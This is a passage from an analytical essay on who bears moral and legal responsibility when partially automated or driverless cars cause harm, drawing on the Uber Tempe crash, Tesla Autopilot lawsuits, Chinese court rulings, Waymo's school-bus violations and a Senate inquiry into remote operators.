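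A judgment should carry more weight if the person making it knew the relevant facts. People expect more of someone who agreed to supervise a car, and that judgment seems fairly solid because participants needed no technical knowledge to see that a promise matters. Their harsh judgment of the driver who was too slow deserves less weight, because it probably rests on a belief that anyone who tries can watch a reliable machine for an hour. The experiments on supervision are strong evidence against that belief. Of the people recruited in Delft, 137 had never driven a car with partial automation and another 64 rarely drove one.

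Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants how badly people supervise automation, and they say it is an open question whether doing so would change the ratings. This would be easy to test. Half the participants could read the results from the Volvo track before the crash story, and the other half could read only the story. If blame for the driver fell sharply among those who read the results, the original ratings would mostly reflect ignorance of how badly people supervise. If it stayed the same, people would appear to believe that accepting the job of supervising the car is enough to make a driver responsible for the crash, even when many others would also have failed.

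## Crashes and court cases with a human at the wheel

Prosecutors and juries have had to decide how much blame a person takes on by agreeing to supervise a car. In Arizona, California and China, prosecutors charged the person who should have been watching, but nobody at the company that made the automation. In Florida, a civil jury divided the fault for a death between the driver and Tesla.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

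On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

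| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then by turns an unknown object and a vehicle | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
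| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software registered an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded as the software began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it never detected that something was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber taught its safety drivers to expect them and its test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times.

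Uber deliberately restricted the car's automatic braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system waited one second without warning the driver. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

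When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the one-second pause alone would have made little difference. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the braking build up four times as quickly.

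The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. But Uber solved the radar problem within nine months of the crash, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably optimistic.

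While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Throughout the trip, her account was streaming a television show to her phone.

An alert driver had a fair chance of stopping before hitting Herzberg and a very good chance of at least slowing down. The road curved before the crash site, and the NTSB accepts that even a careful driver might not have seen her until the car came out of the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculates that the driver then had 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible. That estimate looks cautious, because the car was 243 feet away and needed about 73 feet to stop, which leaves 170 feet, or about 2.6 seconds at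 that speed. In the takeover experiments, people using Level 2 systems took 2.14 seconds on average, which is longer than the NTSB's estimate but shorter than 2.6 seconds.

### Who was in charge of the car in Tempe

Vasquez is mainly the answer to Nyholm's questions about supervision and about stopping the car. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and she could have taken control at once by touching any of the controls. She also had macro-level understanding. She had completed about three weeks of training and driven the same route 73 times with the automation on, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.

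Uber decided how the car drove, and its preference for smooth driving over hard braking helped determine how fast the car hit Herzberg. In many other crashes, such decisions have little to do with the harm. Uber's engineers also understood the system's limits in far more detail than Vasquez could.

If responsibility depends on who was able to monitor the car, it falls on both Vasquez and Uber. Vasquez was best placed to see the road, and Uber could monitor her through a camera in the car that recorded her. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their reviews caught 18 safety drivers breaking the company's ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Uber usually checked only after someone had reported a problem, so these figures don't show how common phone use was, but they do show that managers knew it happened.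 The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A colleague in the passenger seat might have spotted Herzberg, and would have discouraged the driver from watching television. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

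The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and failure to guard against complacency contributed to the crash. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

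The NTSB does not assign blame, so these findings are not a ranking of it. The law bars people who sue for damages over an accident from using the agency's report as evidence. The NTSB calls Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. If the effect is typical, a company that puts one person alone in such a car for hours should expect it.

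### One job, and one defendant

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision about charges to Sheila Polk, the attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter is barely a page long and gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the company had done nothing criminal, that nobody could prove it had, or that Arizona's offences did not fit what it did. She wrote it eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She recommended that the police get an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

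Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, so no civil court ruled on the company's part in her death.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, the court may reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

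The two sides at the sentencing hearing came close to debating whether Nyholm's supervisor or Nyholm's engineers were responsible. Billeaud and Snow, in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, report that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee, and that a crash had been a matter of time. The defence also said that the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, while she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide which account was true. The difference matters morally because a driver who looks down to read her employer's messages has a much better complaint against the employer than one who is watching television.

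The law journal article asks whether anyone can reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly when the system fails. That is a better question about an attentive driver who gets a second's warning than about Vasquez, who had several seconds in which to see Herzberg and spent nearly all of them looking down. Tempe is also an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez had real control and neglected it. The prosecutors' decisions do fit Elish's idea, since they pursued the lowest-ranking person involved for five years and declined to prosecute the company in a one-page letter.

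### A red light in Gardena

The second criminal case involved a privately owned Tesla, and no employer was watching the driver through a camera. On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light on a local street at 74 mph and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

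The answers to Nyholm's questions point to the driver more clearly here than in Tempe. Riad had the duty to supervise and could have braked at any time. He was best placed to see that the freeway was ending, and needed no technical knowledge to recognise it. Drivers also normally choose Autopilot's maximum speed, though Tesla decided how the system would handle the end of a freeway and whether it would keep working on the street beyond.

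Tesla was better placed to know how its customers behaved with the system. By August 2023, federal regulators were investigating at least 35 crashes and 17 deaths since 2016 that involved its driver assistance, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). That December, six months after Riad was sentenced, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix the system meant to ensure that drivers were paying attention, Fortune (2023) reported.

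Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) wrote that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash while using a partially automated driving system. He first pleaded not guilty, then no contest, which let him accept conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison. The judge instead gave him two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

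The conviction was for gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. Danaher thinks a person can deserve punishment for this, so on his account Riad was a fitting target and there was no retribution gap. But the widow of one victim told reporters that she blamed both Riad and Tesla, and that probation was too lenient. A harsher sentence for Riad could have met her complaint about leniency, but it would not have held Tesla responsible.

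Claims Journal reported that experts saw the charges as a warning to other drivers. Such a warning makes sense as a deterrent for people who know they are taking a risk, but it is much less likely to work on a driver who has gradually stopped paying attention because the car has performed well for months. Because Riad pleaded no contest, no jury decided whether his trust in Autopilot made him less to blame.

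### Asleep in the passenger seat

The overtrusting driver in one Chinese case deserves little sympathy. The man, surnamed Wang, had been drinking. He fitted his car with a device that mimicked a hand gripping the steering wheel, switched on the driver assistance and went to sleep in the passenger seat.

Nyholm's questions are hard to apply here because nobody was supervising the car. Wang was asleep at the moment of danger and could not have braked, and even awake he would have struggled to do so from the passenger seat. But he had started the trip, chosen the destination and deliberately given up control, so his responsibility may trace back to those choices, as a drunk driver's traces back to the first drink.

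The device is also good evidence of macro-level understanding, at least on the point that the system needed a human, because a person fits an imitation hand only if he has learned that the car requires a real one. It also stopped the car from detecting that nobody was there.

On February 13, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published the case as No. 271 in its series of guiding cases, which are meant to make Chinese courts decide similar cases alike. According to People's Daily, citing the court's release, the rule is that an assistance system cannot replace the human as driver. Someone who activates the system is still the person performing the driving task and is responsible for driving safely. Someone who also uses a self-installed accessory to evade the car's monitoring remains the driver even when not in the driver's seat.

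This test holds the person who switches the system on responsible, as Germany's does for Level 3 cars. Unlike drivers under the German rule, Wang was not allowed to look away, and defeating the car's checks did not give him that permission. The Bavarian Supreme Court had taken a similar view of tampering in 2024.

The charge was dangerous driving, which in China covers driving drunk whether or not anybody gets hurt. The court therefore had to decide only whether Wang was driving, not whether he or the maker had caused any harm, which made the case fairly easy. In another case from the same batch, the court ruled that when the police hold a driver fully responsible for an accident because he fled the scene, judges must still ask what caused the accident, and must disregard the flight if it contributed nothing. By the same reasoning, if Wang had crashed, showing that he was legally the driver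 would not have been enough to settle how much of the crash he caused.

The rule gives judges no guidance on companies that sell such devices or on carmakers whose monitoring can be fooled with a cheap accessory. Carmakers can hardly claim now that these devices are a surprise. The court complained that drivers buy them to take their hands off the wheel for long periods.

A court in Wuhan has since ruled on the case of a man who used no device and stayed in the driver's seat. At about two in the morning on October 18, 2025, after a night of drinking, he switched on Level 2 assistance, limited the speed to between 40 and 50 km/h and set off for home. Five minutes later, when the car stopped at a red light, he was asleep, and firefighters had to break a window to reach him. The court held that he was still the driver and sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and a fine of 3,000 yuan,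 according to Huanqiu.

He should not have driven drunk, with or without the assistance, when he could have taken a taxi. The car did stop at the light, and he might argue that the assistance made the trip safer than if he had steered himself, but that would not justify either choice.

### Who pays for Key Largo

No court in these criminal cases had to decide the maker's share of the responsibility, but a federal jury in Miami did so on August 1, 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

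On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the court heard their cases together.

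McGee, like Riad, had the duty to supervise and the power to brake, and he could have seen the intersection if he had looked up. Tesla had decided how the system would behave, which roads it would work on and how it would check that the driver was paying attention. The two sides fought over what McGee understood. He plainly knew that bending down would take his eyes off the road, but he may not have known what the car would do in the meantime.

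The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly of the system's limits. They said McGee had been careless partly because he was misled about what the car could do. Either claim can succeed even if the driver was also at fault. A design may be defective because it leaves ordinary careless people to do a job they predictably do badly, and a warning may be inadequate even if the driver who needed it was also looking for a phone.

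Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the speed control. After the verdict, Tesla accused the plaintiffs of inventing a story that blamed the car when the driver had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

McGee's admission settles less than Tesla suggested, because a driver can honestly accept responsibility for a death to which someone else also contributed. Tesla's stronger argument about causation is that people drop phones in ordinary cars too, and some of them bend down to look. To hold Tesla liable, the jury had to believe that McGee would have acted differently with better warnings, or that a better-designed car would have prevented the crash or made it less severe despite what he did.

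Tesla also faced a dispute over evidence it had not produced. The company said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the evidence was there. A carmaker that records how its cars behave also controls much of the evidence a court later sees.

### How 33 per cent became $243 million

The jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee. It then added punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish a defendant and not to compensate anyone. The sums work out roughly as follows:

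- The plaintiffs' losses came to about $129 million.
- Tesla owes a third of that, or 0.33 × 129 = $42.6 million.
- McGee's share is 0.67 × 129 = $86.4 million, which Tesla does not have to pay.
- The punitive damages are $200 million, all of it against Tesla.
- Tesla's bill is therefore 42.6 + 200 = $242.6 million, which newspapers rounded to $243 million.

Punitive damages make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes. If the jury had awarded only compensatory damages, Tesla would have owed about half as much as McGee.

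The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla in the appeal, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a jury that found the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for punishing the company. It also argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

The second argument might succeed, but the first is weak. The percentages divide a fixed loss, but blame has no fixed total, so McGee's recklessness does not reduce the blame Tesla might deserve. If Tesla knowingly let people misuse its system, that would be equally bad whether the driver it misled was careful or reckless. Tesla's blame depends on what it knew and did, and the 33 per cent figure is barely relevant to that.

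Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. A judge deciding such a request asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on the evidence it heard, so her refusal does not mean she would have chosen the same percentages.

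Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several of its supporters filed briefs on July 9, 2026. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would impose a duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The objection is serious because a jury looking back at one death will nearly always find some feature that might have prevented it. But an industry can also be slow. In 2017, after the Williston crash and two years before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 systems to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

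Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They must mean three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, since three times the full $129 million would be more than the punitive damages the jury awarded. This cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million.

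The appeal was still pending in August 2026. If the judges remove only the punitive damages, the finding that Tesla was one-third at fault will stand. If they rule for Tesla on liability, McGee alone will be legally responsible for the crash, as Riad was in Gardena.

### Why the maker appears only in the civil case

Prosecutors charged the supervisors in Tempe and Gardena, while the civil jury in Miami found the maker responsible as well as the driver. Most of this difference has ordinary explanations, though juries may also see these companies differently than prosecutors do.

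A criminal court decides whether prosecutors have proved beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant committed a particular offence. It cannot find a driver 67 per cent guilty of manslaughter and assign the rest of the guilt to a carmaker. Prosecutors can also charge a company, but only with an offence that the company itself committed. De Jong's problem of many hands can arise here, because the company's knowledge may be spread among many employees, none of whom was grossly negligent. In a civil case, plaintiffs only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and the jury can divide the fault as it thinks right.

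Criminal and civil cases also differ in who chooses the defendants. Prosecutors chose to charge Vasquez and Riad. Injured people and their lawyers choose whom to sue, and they have good reason to include a company that can pay a large award when the driver probably can't. So neither Tesla's presence in the Florida case nor Uber's absence from the Arizona one is a neutral finding about who mattered most.

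The criminal cases in America also ended in pleas, so no jury ruled on Vasquez's argument about the missing second employee. Both defendants avoided prison, which might mean that the judges thought others shared the blame. The Maricopa County Attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said only that Vasquez's sentence suited the "mitigating and aggravating factors". According to Gizmodo, she also described Vasquez as responsible for operating the vehicle, although software had been steering it for 19 minutes.

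The convictions rest on two of Nyholm's five questions, about who was supervising the car and who could have stopped it. Nobody had to ask who understood the automation best or whose driving style it followed. Those questions came up in Miami because the plaintiffs' claims were about design and warnings. So whether a maker's knowledge matters in court depends a good deal on what kind of case someone brings.

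A single verdict is also weak evidence of how the next jury will decide. In 2023 a jury in Riverside County, California, had cleared Tesla over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. The Miami jury gave Tesla a smaller share of the fault than the nearly half implied by the ratings in Awad's national survey, but the survey participants judged a different scenario and were not dividing up damages.

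### The cases that settle

Most evidence of how juries would divide responsibility never appears, because companies settle before trial. *Mendoza v. Tesla* would have been an informative trial. At about four in the morning on February 18, 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was travelling on Interstate 680 in California in a Model S with Autopilot on. The car hit a fire engine at about 70 mph. The engine was parked across the lanes to protect the scene of an earlier accident. Mendoza Martinez died, and his brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured.

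Here the person who should have been supervising was among the victims, so a jury would have had to decide what he had been led to believe and how far any inattention on his part should count against his family. The plaintiffs claimed that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements had systematically misled customers. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their claim that Tesla had concealed the system's limits but let their claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. He considered the name misleading, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), but his ruling didn't establish that it misled this particular driver or caused his death.

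Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury heard the case, and the terms are confidential. IT之家 attributes the settlement to Chhabria's ruling. That is plausible, but a company may also settle to avoid legal fees, bad publicity or the public reading of its internal emails, and a family may accept because it needs the money or cannot face a trial. Even if the amount leaked, it would not show how fault was divided.

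In June 2026 Tesla also settled a case over a pedestrian's death in a crash involving Full Self-Driving. Tesla is probably most likely to settle the cases in which it expects to do badly. The verdicts may therefore make drivers look more responsible, and makers less responsible, than they would if juries had decided every crash.

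## Driverless services and their remote staff

In the Tempe, Gardena and Key Largo cases, someone was in the driver's seat, and each case began with what that person had done. In a robotaxi that seat is empty, and the passenger, the company, its remote staff and its engineers share the driver's old role. The best-documented driverless case so far involved a car that had no passenger either.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

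On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus that was picking up children, after a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, gave the car a wrong answer. It happened at about 7:55 a.m. in clear weather on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way.

The NTSB reconstructed the order of events from video. The Waymo car was coming towards the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent answered, another car went past the Waymo car in the lane to its right. The agent then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it.

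The software stopped the car correctly, and the car drove on after a human gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not established what the car would have done without an answer, so it is not yet clear whether the human caused the violation.

This is the most independent record of remote assistance going wrong, and it is still preliminary. It leaves out what the agent saw on the screen, how long the agent looked, and how much the reply affected the software's decision. Those facts would show whether the agent was careless. According to its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo grades its agents on correctness and handling time, and takes them off live work after a mistake until they retrain. Grading agents on handling time gives them a somewhat better excuse for a hasty look.

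### The five questions and an empty car

There was no passenger to hold responsible. Someone or something at Waymo had sent the car out, so it was the company that started it. A passenger, unlike the agent, could have seen the bus through the window. But the software sends its queries to remote staff, so even a passenger who saw the flashing lights would not have known that it had sent a query about them.

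The agent supervised the car for a few seconds at most. Waymo's agents don't follow a car between requests. Germany's technical supervisor can switch a car off, but Waymo does not describe any way for its agents to do so. A "yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was, so the agent had some power to stop it, but only by answering a question that someone else had framed. The agent had no say in how the car drove. Waymo says agents must pass a test on each type of request before they handle live ones. If so, this agent knew what the question meant, but may not have known that the car would move off because of the answer.

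Waymo's engineers designed the car to send a question and decided how it would use the reply. They understand the system best and can change it, but none of them was watching that street. The company as a whole fits all of Nyholm's descriptions. It runs the cars, can withdraw them, decides how they drive, collects their data and employs the people who understand them.

In the invented example of the town shuttle, the answer depended on how one weighted the questions, because the four parties worked for different organisations. In Austin the weights hardly matter, since the answer to nearly every question is Waymo. Within the company, the design of the job seems more important than the agent's slip, because anyone who has staff answer questions in seconds should expect some wrong answers. Suppose that one agent in 200 misreads such a scene (the figure is made up). Two agents answering independently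 would both misread it about once in 40,000 times. Both would misread a poor picture, so the real gain would be smaller, but a second opinion on anything that might be a school bus would have required very little of Waymo.

### A car that did not want to be in the way

By January, Waymo had good reason to be careful about buses, because the previous autumn its cars had repeatedly stopped for school buses and then driven on too early. Waymo explained why this happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

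Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known problems until a software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. A safety committee approved a quick fix on October 30, and the last car received it on November 17, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 citations from that period. It decided on a formal recall only on December 2, after every car had received the new software.

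Nyholm's question about driving style bears directly on the cause here. Waymo reasonably wanted its cars not to obstruct buses, but the software applied that preference at the wrong moment. No passenger chose that setting. According to the report, Waymo owned all 3,067 cars. It also operated them and made the driving system, so it could repair the whole fleet without asking anybody.

The account of the fault is plausible and unusually detailed, but it comes from the company itself. It also doesn't explain what happened on January 12, when the cars had already had the fix for almost two months.

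### The decision to keep driving

In November the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets between August and March 2026, and that Waymo had paid them all on time. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, took the payments as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing. He said "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

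Waymo said in its defence that its cars pass thousands of school buses safely every week, had hit nobody in these incidents and do better than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. But by the rough estimate of Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, the cars were perhaps ten times worse than humans at this task (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The dispute can't be settled without a count of how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each met, which neither side has published.

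Waymo could also argue that a pause would send its customers into cars with human drivers. By the company's own figures, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles. That is a real consideration, but Waymo had other options. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or avoided school buses by using the online apps that track them.

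If anyone at Waymo deserves moral blame, the people who turned down the district are stronger candidates than the agent in Michigan. They had weeks of evidence, several alternatives and time to think, whereas the agent had only a few seconds to answer one question.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked on November 9, 2026, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said that every car had the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January 12 incident. Its recommendations will not be binding, whereas an NHTSA investigation can lead to another recall.

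Incidents in Austin are unusually easy to document because the city's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a robotaxi illegally pass a school bus. A city may therefore have no recorded violations only because its buses have no cameras.

### Can the car turn down bad advice?

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned assured him that the car makes the final decision and would not act on dangerous advice. His staff replied that the Austin case casts doubt on this (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). In August 2026 a Waymo spokesman repeated that the technology "can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe" (Colorado Politics, *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC*).

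The claim and the incident are compatible only if the claim is narrower than it sounds. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following an agent's suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. That car could check the suggestion against its own sensor data. In Austin, the software requested help interpreting the scene because it could not do so reliably itself, so it had no reliable way to check the answer. The car's sensors might well have stopped it from hitting a child in the road, as Waymo said of the earlier incidents, but they did not stop it from breaking a rule meant to keep cars away before any child steps out.

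In a safer design, if the agent says the signals are off, the car might wait for a second source to agree. It would not need to wait if the agent says they are on, because the worst result is then a delay.

If the software really makes the final decision, as the companies claim, then a wrong answer from an agent is only one input to a decision that the company's product made. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, compared remote assistance to phoning a friend, but a quiz show contestant who phones a friend still has to give the answer. Waymo can't consistently say that its agents merely advise and also that an agent's mistake explains the violation.

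### What seven companies told the senator

Senator Edward Markey sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote staff on February 3, 2026. He published the results on March 31, asked NHTSA to investigate, and said he was drafting legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)).

Every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies measure interventions differently and that its numbers could mislead. Motional came closest to answering, disclosing that about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. But it didn't reveal the total number of sessions, so these percentages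 can't show whether its cars need help less often.

Waymo also argued that a raw count of requests would be misleading, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. The objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and that figure would have answered it.

He also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo also declined to answer this question, in a letter dated February 17. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its account of the Austin incident. Waymo may not have considered passing a school bus a near miss, but the episode shows how much the public record depends on outside investigators.

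The companies were a little more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. The table gives one-way delays in milliseconds, with a dash where Markey's report has no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
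| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous in remote assistance, where the car keeps driving itself or stands still while it waits. These delays are also short compared with the seconds an agent takes to look and reply. In Austin, the bus was stationary with its arms out both before the question and after the answer, so a lag of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain what happened.

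Latency matters most at Tesla, which provided no figure for it, because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. They can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination and restart its systems. Staff watch a queue of requests for help and the software connects them to a car, so they do not choose when to use these powers. Waymo has a much weaker tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph off a fast road and onto the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

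None of the seven companies describes staff who both watch moving cars continuously and can stop them, so none of these jobs involves supervising a car the way Rafaela Vasquez's job in Tempe did.

### Licences and offices abroad

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence, pass an English test and learn American road rules. No other company in the inquiry uses staff abroad. All the others require an American licence, though Motional makes an exception for a few employees whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey's office argues that Waymo's practice is a safety risk because a foreign licence doesn't show that someone knows American road rules.

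The worry is reasonable, since school bus rules differ between countries. But the one documented failure involved an agent in Michigan. Markey asks in his report whether that agent had an American licence. Either way, moving the Philippine jobs to the United States would not have prevented the mistake. Training on the particular question matters more than a general licence, and Waymo says it trains and tests for each type of request. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and found that it followed recommended practice written by companies in the industry.

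Working conditions also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, according to Interiano, while May Mobility's agents work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. No experiment has yet compared these shift lengths and breaks for people who answer requests from driverless cars.

### Forty-three cars for each agent

Waymo told Markey that its ratio of agents to vehicles was confidential. But in the same letter it wrote that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time and that its fleet has over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent.

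Each agent serves fewer than 43 cars on the road, because some of the cars counted in that figure are charging or parked. However, the 70 agents include the specialist team for collisions, and each agent is allowed to answer only the types of request they have qualified for.

Waymo's other numbers imply an upper limit on the average human attention per ride. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week at the time, or about 34 for each hour of an agent's work. If the agents spent all of their time on rides, each ride would get about 106 seconds of human attention on average.

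This rules out the suspicion that people in distant offices are secretly driving the cars or continuously watching them, but it rules out little else. An average of 106 seconds is equally consistent with ten quick answers on every ride and one answer in every 50 rides. Waymo's cars would be much less autonomous in the first case, and only the figures that the companies withheld could show which case is closer to the truth.

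### Asleep in the back

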